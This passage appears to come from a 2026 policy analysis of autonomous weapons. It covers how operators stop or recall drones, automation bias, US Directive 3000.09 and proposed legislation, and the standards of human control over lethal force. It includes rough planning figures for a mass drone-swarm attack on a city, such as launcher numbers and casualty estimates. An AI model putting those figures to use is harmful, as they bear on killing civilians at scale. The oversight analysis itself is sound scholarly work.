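The two results are closer than they look. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment chose between two options, so random advice would match their own answer about half the time and give them little reason to change it. If nearly all the changes came after a disagreement, people changed their answer in almost half of the disagreements. Both experiments show that people defer to a machine without good reason. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, not trained crews, and neither experiment measured how long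 a person takes to stop a weapon that is already attacking. Wrong answers didn't kill anyone in either experiment, and the risk of killing someone might make people either more careful or more inclined to let the machine decide.

ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that automation bias and short decision times lead on-the-loop supervisors to approve a weapon's decisions without scrutiny. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defensive systems that have to react faster. The Patriot crew had a minute, but they lacked information that would have made them doubt the screen, and five more seconds would not have supplied it. The launcher with 100 drones would also meet the standard easily, since it releases one drone every 12 seconds. A minimum time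 would rule out supervision that leaves people almost no time to decide, but it would not reduce automation bias.

### Who should hold the power to stop

A supervisor who notices a fault and believes it is real may still lack the authority to stop the weapon, or may think that someone else will stop it. Giving everyone that authority is not enough if nobody thinks it is their job. *The Law of Stop* describes a civilian example from February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes, and although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, nobody did until a member of staff arrived. The man died ten days later.

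A crew can make stopping more or less likely by deciding how many people have to agree. Suppose two people are watching a weapon, and each would recognise a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly stop a sound weapon on 2% of missions. If either can stop it alone, the crew catches 96% of real faults and wrongly stops about 4% of missions. If both must agree, wrongful stops fall to one in 2,500 missions, but the crew catches only 64% of real faults. These figures assume that the two people judge independently, which the Patriot operators did not.

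The better rule depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does. In an attack on a fixed target, it often does little, because the crew can launch again an hour later. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a wasted mission, the supervisor should stop the attack as soon as he thinks the chance of a fault is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. For such attacks, it makes sense to let anyone in the crew call a halt.

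Air defence is different because stopping can kill people too. Suppose a crew believes that five people will die if it holds fire against a real missile, and two will die if it fires at a friendly aircraft. To minimise expected deaths, it should hold fire only if it thinks the chance that the target is friendly is above 5 in 7, or 71%. A crew that sees a missile symbol, gets no IFF reply and has learned to trust both will put the chance far below that. Telling the crew to be more cautious would therefore have achieved little, but a working link to headquarters could have changed its estimate.

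Sometimes the person best placed to stop a weapon is outside its crew. The pilot of the F-16 that the battery mistook for an Iraqi missile knew he was friendly, but he could stop the battery only by firing at it. A shared emergency channel on which any friendly unit could tell a battery to hold fire would be safer. But an enemy who obtained the channel's authentication key could switch off a city's defences during a raid.

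Fewer people should probably be able to restart a weapon than to stop it. If the private who called a halt can also cancel it, an impatient officer may press him to do so before anyone has found the fault. Letting only a commander outside the crew restart the weapon means someone has to explain to him what went wrong. But a crew that expects a long argument after every halt will call fewer of them. *The Law of Stop* examined forty AI laws and policies from several countries and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

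### Whether a swarm can be a weapon of mass destruction

If nobody stops a failing weapon, only its supply of munitions limits the damage. Zachary Kallenborn has argued that a large armed swarm that chooses its own targets can be a weapon of mass destruction, because it could cause mass harm and nobody could control it well enough to keep it from harming civilians.

In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A drone swarm has far less explosive power than an atomic bomb. If each drone carries a kilogram of explosive, 1,000 drones carry one tonne, whereas the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes. But this comparison understates the danger of a swarm, because most of a large bomb's energy goes into buildings and empty air, while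 a drone that finds a person needs only a small charge to kill them.

Counting deaths is a fairer test. Suppose half of the drones get through the defences, half of those find someone, and each strike kills one person. A swarm of 1,000 drones would then kill 250 people, and a swarm of 10,000 would kill 2,500. If the drones find crowds and each strike kills five people, the larger swarm would kill 12,500. The chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people, so 10,000 drones could kill as many people as a chemical weapon, but 1,000 probably could not.

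Range and endurance are bigger obstacles than payload or, for a state at war, supply, since Ukraine and Russia now make small drones by the million. An attacker using drones as short-ranged as the Kargu has to launch them from the edge of the city or smuggle them in, as Ukraine did in June 2025. People take cover once the first drones strike, and a drone flying over empty streets soon runs out of battery, so the attacker would need to release nearly all of them at once. At five drones a minute, one launcher would take more than 33 hours to release 10,000. Releasing them in ten minutes would take 200 undiscovered launchers close to the target.

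Kallenborn's second reason, the lack of control, depends on how the swarm works. A nerve agent can't be switched off once it is in the air, but a crew that wants to stop a swarm can do so if its drones hold short authorisation leases. An attacker who means to kill civilians won't want to stop it, so the lack of control adds nothing to the harm in that case. Scale alone doesn't determine whether a weapon meets the 1948 definition either. American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 with incendiary bombs, which the definition does not cover.

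Kallenborn's claim therefore holds for a swarm of about 10,000 drones that hunt people, which a rich state could build, but not for every armed swarm. STM says one operator commanded 20 Kargus in May 2026, and that swarm could have made at most 20 strikes.

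## Why armed forces field weapons they cannot recall

A radio receiver, a watching supervisor and a short authorisation lease make a weapon easier to stop. They also require money or staff, and an enemy with a jammer can exploit a weapon's dependence on a link. Armed forces that omit these safeguards usually expect heavy jamming, very little time to react or too few operators.

### The military case

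Jamming is the strongest reason. It can cut a drone's link to its operator, so both sides in Ukraine have built drones that can finish an attack without that link. Russia deployed one of them, the V2U, in February 2025, according to Just Security. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases that June, operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, but nobody could call a drone back after its link dropped.

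American officials put more weight on speed. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the pace of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but contains none. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can be true only if it excludes older automatic defences such as the Phalanx.

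Cheap drones also need people to fly them. Flying 1,000 drones at once takes 1,000 pilots if each controls one, but only 50 if each controls 20. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes as an answer to slow weapons buying. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The planners describe its mission as building affordable unmanned weapons in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side does.

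Armed forces also field these weapons because they fear opponents with fewer restraints. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum names no competitor or weapon, though the V2U would be an obvious example.

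Trump also presented military AI as a way to protect American troops. Hegseth made a more specific version of this argument in a 28 September 2026 memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. A unit under daily drone attack may well be safer with a gun that makes occasional mistakes than with a better one that arrives next year. Autonomy can also protect drone crews. A ground station that keeps transmitting reveals its position, so a crew that launches a drone and drives off is harder to find.

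Most of these reasons support letting a weapon attack without waiting for approval, but they don't explain why nobody should be able to recall it. A commander short of time or operators loses little if an autonomous drone also carries a receiver and obeys any stop order that gets through. Jamming requires only that the drone be able to work without its link. The narrower reasons for leaving out the receiver are that it adds some cost and weight and that an enemy might send it forged stop commands.

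British policy does not rule out weapons that cannot be recalled. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepted that people may provide it by setting the weapon's limits beforehand. The British debate over whether people must keep choosing targets therefore depends largely on what counts as a choice. A commander who approves a search area and a target profile has made a choice, even though he has not seen the vehicle that the drone will hit.

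### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for building and using them and specifies who must approve them.

Its main rule on stopping requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get further operator input if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend.

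The directive allows weapons that nobody can recall. A munition without a receiver cannot obtain further input, but it complies by terminating when it reaches its time or area limit. The directive also doesn't clearly cover a change of mind after launch. If a ceasefire begins while a munition has three hours left on its timer, the munition can still complete an engagement within the limits its crew set.

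Other clauses come closer to requiring an off switch. Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. A strict reading of this principle would rule out an AI-guided drone with no receiver. But the principle does not say that a person must be able to deactivate the system remotely, and it does not apply to a radar-seeking munition that follows fixed rules without AI.

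The well-known 2012 rule required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not pick new targets when its link failed. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, so designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what the weapon must do when the link fails. The current glossary mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link still needs senior approval, because it has an autonomous mode.

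Senior officials must approve the weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The table shows how the rules apply to weapons that the United States might propose.

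| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives onto a tank its operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| The same drone, if it picks a new target whenever the link fails | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised sentry gun that fires at people | Yes | The exemption for local defence covers only objects |
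| Munition like the Harpy | Yes | Autonomous and not defensive |

Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against objects are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. After smaller software changes, testers must still check that critical safety features have not got worse. In principle, this check should catch an update that makes a drone break off fewer attacks.

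In cases of urgent military need, the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. A waiver removes the requirement that these officials verify, before approving the design, that the weapon will terminate an engagement. The weapon must still terminate or obtain operator input, and it must still pass a separate legal review, because both requirements also appear elsewhere in the directive.

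### What changed between 2012 and 2023

In a Department of Defense news report, a defence official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation bias study, headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy at the time. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the text in the same way.

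The definition of an autonomous weapon quoted in FAS's *weapons autonomy*, a note on the 2012 directive, refers to a "human operator". The 2023 text uses only "operator", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

Other changes matter more for stopping:

- The 2012 rule on terminating an engagement mentioned only time. The 2023 rule adds area and other constraints.
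- In 2012 a weapon that could not finish in time had to terminate or "seek" operator input. It must now "obtain" that input, so sending a question into heavy jamming is not enough.
- The explicit rule on lost communications disappeared.
- The exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels is new.

The revision also added the AI principles and a working group to support the senior reviewers. On balance, it made the termination rule somewhat stricter and exempted more defensive weapons from review.

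### The order to rewrite the directive

Besides ordering a review, Trump's 2026 presidential memorandum told the secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum is dated 5 June (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026), so the deadline was 3 September.

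No revised directive had been made public by early December 2026. The department may still have met its deadline, since the military approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The 2023 text is the latest known version, and it includes the termination rule. It is not known whether the revised directive will keep that rule.

The memorandum gives some reason to expect that the Pentagon will keep the duty to terminate when no input arrives. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But a future directive could satisfy this definition by requiring only a link that works when nobody is jamming it. The duty to terminate is what protects people under a drone that has lost contact, and the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep it.

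### The tank formation that scatters

In a scenario described by Just Security, a brigade's drone swarm arrives at least 20 minutes after reconnaissance found a tank formation, and the tanks have since scattered to seek cover. It is hard to say whether the directive allows the drones to hunt them one by one.

Just Security argues that the directive does not make clear how tightly defined a target group must be. The glossary partly answers this. Under its definition, a general class of targets does not count as a "specific target group", so a semi-autonomous swarm may not simply attack any tank it finds.

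The remaining question is whether the brigade selected the formation or the individual tanks in it. If it selected the formation, the brigade's permission to attack ended when the formation broke up. If it selected the tanks, the swarm may still attack them, provided that it can tell them from other tanks. It cannot do this if it has only learned what a tank looks like, but a reconnaissance drone that had followed each one without a break could pass on their positions.

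Distance makes it harder for a swarm to attack only the tanks its operators selected. If the swarm arrives 20 minutes after the sighting, a formation moving at 30 kilometres an hour could have travelled 10 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If that circle contains the formation's ten tanks and five others, on average a third of the tanks the drones find will be ones that nobody selected. Some of those may be friendly, or their crews may be surrendering. If the swarm had arrived two minutes after the sighting, the circle would have covered only about 3 square kilometres.

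The directive accepts some uncertainty. It counts a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that its sensor will detect only the selected targets. A crew firing at tanks it saw two minutes earlier could reasonably claim to meet this standard, but the claim would be hard to defend if 20 minutes had passed and the tanks had dispersed.

The most sensible reading is that the swarm's permission has ended unless it can still identify the original tanks. It should ask its operator for a new decision and turn back if no answer arrives. A commander could object that tanks would then escape every attack by scattering, which crews already do when they expect one. He can either keep a reconnaissance drone overhead or use a swarm that has passed senior review as an autonomous weapon and may search an area for any enemy tank. In the second case, the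 reviewers will at least have considered the risk to other vehicles before launch.

Even on this reading, the directive does not settle whether seven tanks out of ten are still the same formation if the other three leave. The brigade could decide this before launch, for example by requiring the swarm to request approval again if fewer than eight tanks remain within 500 metres of one another. Otherwise, the programmer who wrote the tracking software will have made the decision without knowing it. Just Security notes that it would then be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible for an unlawful strike.

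### How a failure to stop could widen a war

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports warnings from AI researchers and international organisations that weapons with little human control could quickly escalate wars. An attack after a ceasefire could do this, because the other side cannot easily tell a stray munition from a deliberate violation. As a country acquires more weapons it cannot recall, it can more easily blame them for a deliberate attack, and its government is less likely to be believed when an attack really was an accident.

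A stray weapon can also draw another country into a war. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Some early reports blamed Russia, and that could have drawn in NATO. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders were saying it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but the case shows how useful it can be to have a day to check where a weapon came from.

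Two automated forces might escalate a mistake in less than a day. Suppose each side has software that answers every incoming drone by launching drones at the place it came from, and one drone crosses to the other side by mistake. If each drone provokes 1.5 in reply on average, and each flight takes three minutes, the tenth reply will contain about 58 drones and start half an hour after the mistake. By then the two sides will have launched about 170. If each drone provokes only 0.8 in reply on average, the exchange ends after about five drones in total.

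An exchange of drone attacks dies out if the product of the two sides' reply rates is less than one. If one side sends 1.5 drones for each it receives and the other sends 0.5, the product is 0.75. A country can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without an agreement by limiting its own replies enough, though this means leaving some attacks unanswered. Human approval also helps by slowing the exchange. If a person on each side takes 15 minutes to approve each reply, ten replies take three hours instead of 30 minutes, which is long enough for someone to telephone the other side.

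No armed force is publicly known to have automated retaliation in this way, and drones run out much faster than orders on a stock exchange. The more likely danger is a local clash that starts by mistake and gives leaders a reason to keep fighting. If automated patrols meet 100 times a day and only one meeting in 10,000 produces a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one within a year is about 97%.

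### Whether commanders avoid weapons they do not trust

One reply to these fears is that commanders have strong reasons of their own to avoid unreliable weapons. A drone that does not follow orders may hit friendly troops, reveal an operation or waste ammunition. On this view, armed forces will keep people in control as long as the technology is poor.

There is some evidence that armed forces are cautious with these weapons. Users of Anduril's Altius reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, and Just Security adds that armed forces often impose such restrictions because the technology still has weaknesses. The US Army was similarly cautious when it put its Patriots on standby in 2003, though this did not prevent the second fatal shootdown.

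Distrust also does less to protect enemy civilians, because a commander worries much less about mistakes that harm them than about a weapon that might attack his own soldiers. Russia tested self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia, where almost everyone they could hit was Ukrainian.

A commander can distrust a weapon only if he knows how it fails. KJZZ describes an October 2026 GAO survey of ten officials, each developing a military AI project for the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the Pentagon division that helps staff follow the department's responsible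 AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Pressure to field weapons quickly can weaken this restraint further. ExecutiveGov reports that under Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Officials who approve a weapon do not have to explain their decision in the same way. This procedure may be reasonable for weapons that shoot down drones, since delay can kill soldiers, but it would be riskier for drones that search for targets on the ground.

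### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also refuse to support weapons they do not trust. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, C4ISRNET reports.

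American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" could include them. The disagreement over weapons was therefore about whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government does. In the June memorandum, Trump rejected such limits and ordered agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, or disable it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Part of this order has a good military reason, since an enemy could steal a supplier's remote off switch. Commanders, unlike companies, also answer to an elected government.

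On the other hand, a supplier may know better than its customer how its model fails. That knowledge matters more for a language model that plans attacks than for simple guidance software. But a contract clause cannot stop a drone in flight, and refusing to supply a large language model would not have prevented Russia from building the V2U, which relies on image recognition.

### Proposals for a minimum in American law

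A directive is easier to change than a statute, and some members of Congress want to put a minimum of human involvement into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's own phrase. Liang reports that it adds several practical requirements:

- human operators must be able to supervise the weapon;
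- the weapon must include methods for intervention or termination, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- it must keep records of how it selected targets.

The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and did not want to ban them.

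Taken literally, the bill's supervision requirement would exclude a drone with no receiver, which the directive allows. Pentagon lawyers might argue that a timer is a method of termination and that supervising the launch is enough. The bill would be clearer if it specified whether an operator must be able to stop the weapon after launch, and what the weapon must do when the operator can't reach it. Enforcement is also a weakness, because the office that would check whether weapons work as intended under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

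The House version instructs the Pentagon to update its directive but leaves more of the content to the department. As Liang describes them, neither version sets a minimum decision time like the five seconds ARI has proposed.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill eight days earlier, and by mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The work would then start again in a Senate committee probably led by Jack Reed, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Reed co-wrote the bill on which most of the Senate's autonomous weapons rules are based.

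## What human control requires

The American directive, and the Senate bill that would put its main phrase into law, rely on "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is one of three standards in the debate over how much control people must keep over lethal force. Nearly every government says people must keep some control, but governments and campaigners disagree about whether someone must be able to stop a weapon after launch or careful decisions beforehand are enough.

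### Three standards

The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes token involvement, such as pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so morally responsible for them. They add that the phrase became popular before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

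Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who developed the idea for Article 36, listed the possibility of timely intervention among its elements. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. That would rule out a long unsupervised search but still let a drone complete the last 30 seconds of an attack without a communications link. Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss, thinks commanders can keep enough control by planning properly, in which case nobody needs to be able to stop the weapon after launch.

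The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control" because a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas "control" suggests something that continues. The US directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgment, which varies with the weapon and the situation, so a gun that defends a ship against missiles may need less than a drone over a town. This does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch, and a timer can satisfy the directive's separate requirement to terminate an engagement. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, "albeit in a disjointed form", and should adopt it as its standard for targeting. He thinks people can establish that control at several stages, including while the weapon is being developed. This view puts the American standard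 close to the campaigners' standard, but a campaigner who insists that people be able to intervene in time would disagree.

The Geneva drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the government experts' draft of 18 December, lists measures for achieving this, including limits on the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. Another measure is that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "or", a drone with a self-destruct timer but no receiver for a deactivation command would satisfy this measure.

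The experts adopted a revised text on 4 September 2026. Their chair described it as requiring control and human judgement, apparently without the qualifier "context-appropriate", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he had earlier asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Türkiye, where STM builds the Kargu, in effect answered yes by putting on record that the words do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

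| Standard | What people must do | Must someone be able to stop the weapon after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Keep real control of each attack and remain responsible for it | Disputed among its supporters |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Exercise the judgment that suits the weapon and the situation | No |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (2025 draft) | Use judgement and control to keep the weapon's effects lawful | No, if the weapon can destroy or deactivate itself |

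Whether a human has decided on an attack depends on what counts as one attack. If a munition's six-hour search is a single attack, the commander's decision to launch covers whatever it hits, but if the attack begins only when the munition finds a radar, nobody has made a decision about it. DiNapoli describes the same difficulty with the phrase "in the loop", using the example of a driver with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but only on the loop if it is defined as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

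### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define meaningful human control precisely. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which sets two conditions for moral responsibility. First, people must be able to respond to strong reasons for acting differently, which someone with a severe phobia may be unable to do. Second, the process by which they decide must be their own, which it isn't if they have been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to machines that carry out people's decisions.

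The first condition, **tracking**, requires the weapon's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons for the attack change. A good record is not enough to show this. In one example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but by looking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that has hit only tanks may have learned to recognise churned-up mud. To test for tracking, an engineer has to ask what the drone would have done if a tractor had been in the mud instead.

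The second condition, **tracing**, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The responsible decision can come long before the harm, as when a driver gets drunk and later causes a crash. A weapon can fail this condition even if everyone means well. Its programmers may know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but thinks the weapon is more capable than it is.

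Suppose a commander sends a swarm of 20 drones to destroy howitzers in a valley. The drones can communicate with one another but have no radio link to any person. They are allowed to search for three hours and are trained to recognise only howitzers. An hour after launch, one crew moves its gun next to a school, another crew surrenders, and the two governments agree to an immediate ceasefire. Each event gives the commander a strong reason to call off an attack, but the swarm fails the tracking condition because none of these events changes its behaviour.

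A swarm without a communications link could still be under human control. Its software would have to recognise the changes that matter, or the commander would have to use it where few such changes can happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the second point about driverless cars, which do not have to cope with cyclists if they have their own lane. A military equivalent would be a 20-minute search of a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships.

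A commander can meet the tracing condition without a radio link, by understanding the swarm before he launches it and accepting that he will have to answer for the results. But a swarm is harder to understand than a single drone. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that the way a swarm reaches its decisions may be completely alien to people. They also identify the behaviour of drones that lose contact with the rest as a problem specific to swarms. A commander who has watched tests of one drone does not know what 20 will do when a hill splits them into two groups.

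Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists six matters that a general would have to consider before launching even a single autonomous drone. These include whether civilians may be present, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether the staff could deactivate the drone immediately. The philosophers doubt that commanders can assess all six properly just because official procedures tell them to.

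A commander who wants to destroy a village might choose a swarm because it will not stop for civilians. The swarm then follows his reasons closely, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that it is under meaningful human control, even though the attack is a crime. They accept this awkward result because they think control is necessary for a weapon to be acceptable, but not sufficient. But the tracking condition cannot settle whether a weapon must be able to stop until somebody specifies whose reasons it has to follow.

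### The argument from the duty to cancel

One argument against weapons that cannot be recalled does not need a complete theory of control. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker must be able to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.
2. A weapon that nobody can reach, and that cannot recognise the change itself, removes that ability.
3. Using such a weapon is therefore impermissible.

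The first premise goes further than Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful but does not expressly require them to keep the means of cancelling it. The drunk driver example suggests how the first duty could imply the second, since someone who will have a duty later should not make himself unable to perform it.

One objection is that the duty covers only what is feasible. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people who have the authority and practical ability to cancel it. On that reading, a commander who has lost contact with a drone does not breach the duty by failing to cancel its attack.

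This objection applies only to the moments before impact. The protocol also requires feasible precautions when an attacker chooses a weapon, and more is feasible at that point. If a crew has two similar drones and only one has a receiver that works in most of the valley, the crew will find it hard to justify launching the other. If jamming would prevent both drones from receiving anything, the receiver makes little difference, but the crew may still be able to wait or shorten the search. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that attackers must keep the ability to cancel wherever they reasonably can.

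The treaty also does not bind Türkiye, Israel or the United States, which have not joined Additional Protocol I. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group in September 2026 that it accepted the Geneva text without regarding its rules as settled customary law. A moral version of the premise would apply to these states too, because a family in the search area is in the same danger whichever treaties the attacker has joined.

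The second premise applies fully only to weapons that cannot recognise any relevant change, and many weapons can recognise some. A radar-seeking munition loses its target when the crew switches off the radar, and a drone with a camera might learn to avoid buses. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far to trust such recognition. Wood and colleagues note that the maker of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises software trained on more than 800,000 images. Played as film, they point out, these would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, and they ask whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical and well-chosen photographs are not. But it is also impossible to tell from the number of images whether any of them showed a crew surrendering.

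The premise applies most clearly to drones that become autonomous when their link to the operator fails, because the operator loses the ability to cancel just as the software starts making the decisions.

### Shells, missiles and long searches

The argument seems too broad. As stated, it would prohibit most artillery, because nobody can recall a shell and an ordinary shell cannot recognise anything. Many missiles also fly for much longer than a shell and cannot be called off. Missiles that make the final choice of target are not new either. Wood and colleagues mention the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick particular ships out of a group.

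The usual reply follows Sparrow's contrast between a tight and a long leash. A gun crew knows its target, and the shell lands within about a minute. An autonomous weapon may search for hours for a target that nobody has chosen.

A rough calculation shows how much the time matters. Suppose that events that would make an attack unlawful, such as a family moving into a house next to the target, happen at random at a particular place, once every ten hours on average. The table shows the chance that at least one has happened since a person last checked.

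| Weapon | Time from last check to impact | Chance of an unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| Autonomous munition, short search | 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| Cruise missile that nobody can redirect | 1 hour | 9.5% |
| Autonomous munition, long search | 6 hours | 45% |
| The same munition, if it recognises four changes in five | 6 hours | 11% |

The reply is therefore an argument against long searches, but not against autonomy itself. On these figures, an autonomous munition that searches for ten minutes is much less likely than a cruise missile aimed at a human-selected building to strike after an unnoticed change. Good recognition of changes can also offset much of the risk added by a longer search, although a munition would have to be very good to recognise four changes out of five.

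The table makes long searches look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that somebody checked the place the weapon hits. If a munition may strike anywhere in 50 square kilometres, its crew has probably not checked most of that area, so the attack may have been unlawful from the start.

In September, the chair of the Geneva expert group similarly distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon selects what to attack. A shell or cruise missile is normally used against the first and a Harpy against the second. The difference remains even if the Harpy searches for only ten minutes, but it matters much less if the crew has just looked over the whole search area.

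### Control through limits set before launch

Roorda argues that commanders exercise control when they plan. If they follow a proper procedure, such as NATO's for selecting targets, they will use an autonomous weapon only where they can expect it to act as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an attack from a distance and in advance, but they object that Roorda assumes present procedures will be good enough for any future weapon.

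The calculation above can be used to limit how long after the last check a weapon may strike. Suppose a commander will accept at most a 2% chance that the attack becomes unlawful without anyone noticing. Near a village where a relevant change happens every ten hours on average, the weapon may strike up to about 12 minutes after the last check. Over a stretch of sea where such a change happens once every 1,000 hours on average, the same 2% limit allows about 20 hours.

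The kind of target also matters. In a working paper for the last session of the expert group, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". This category includes a tank but not a farmhouse, even though the farmhouse becomes a lawful target while soldiers are firing from it. The tank will still be a military object in six hours, whereas the soldiers may have left the farmhouse after ten minutes. The limit would make unnoticed changes rarer, though civilians could still walk up to the tank and its crew could surrender.

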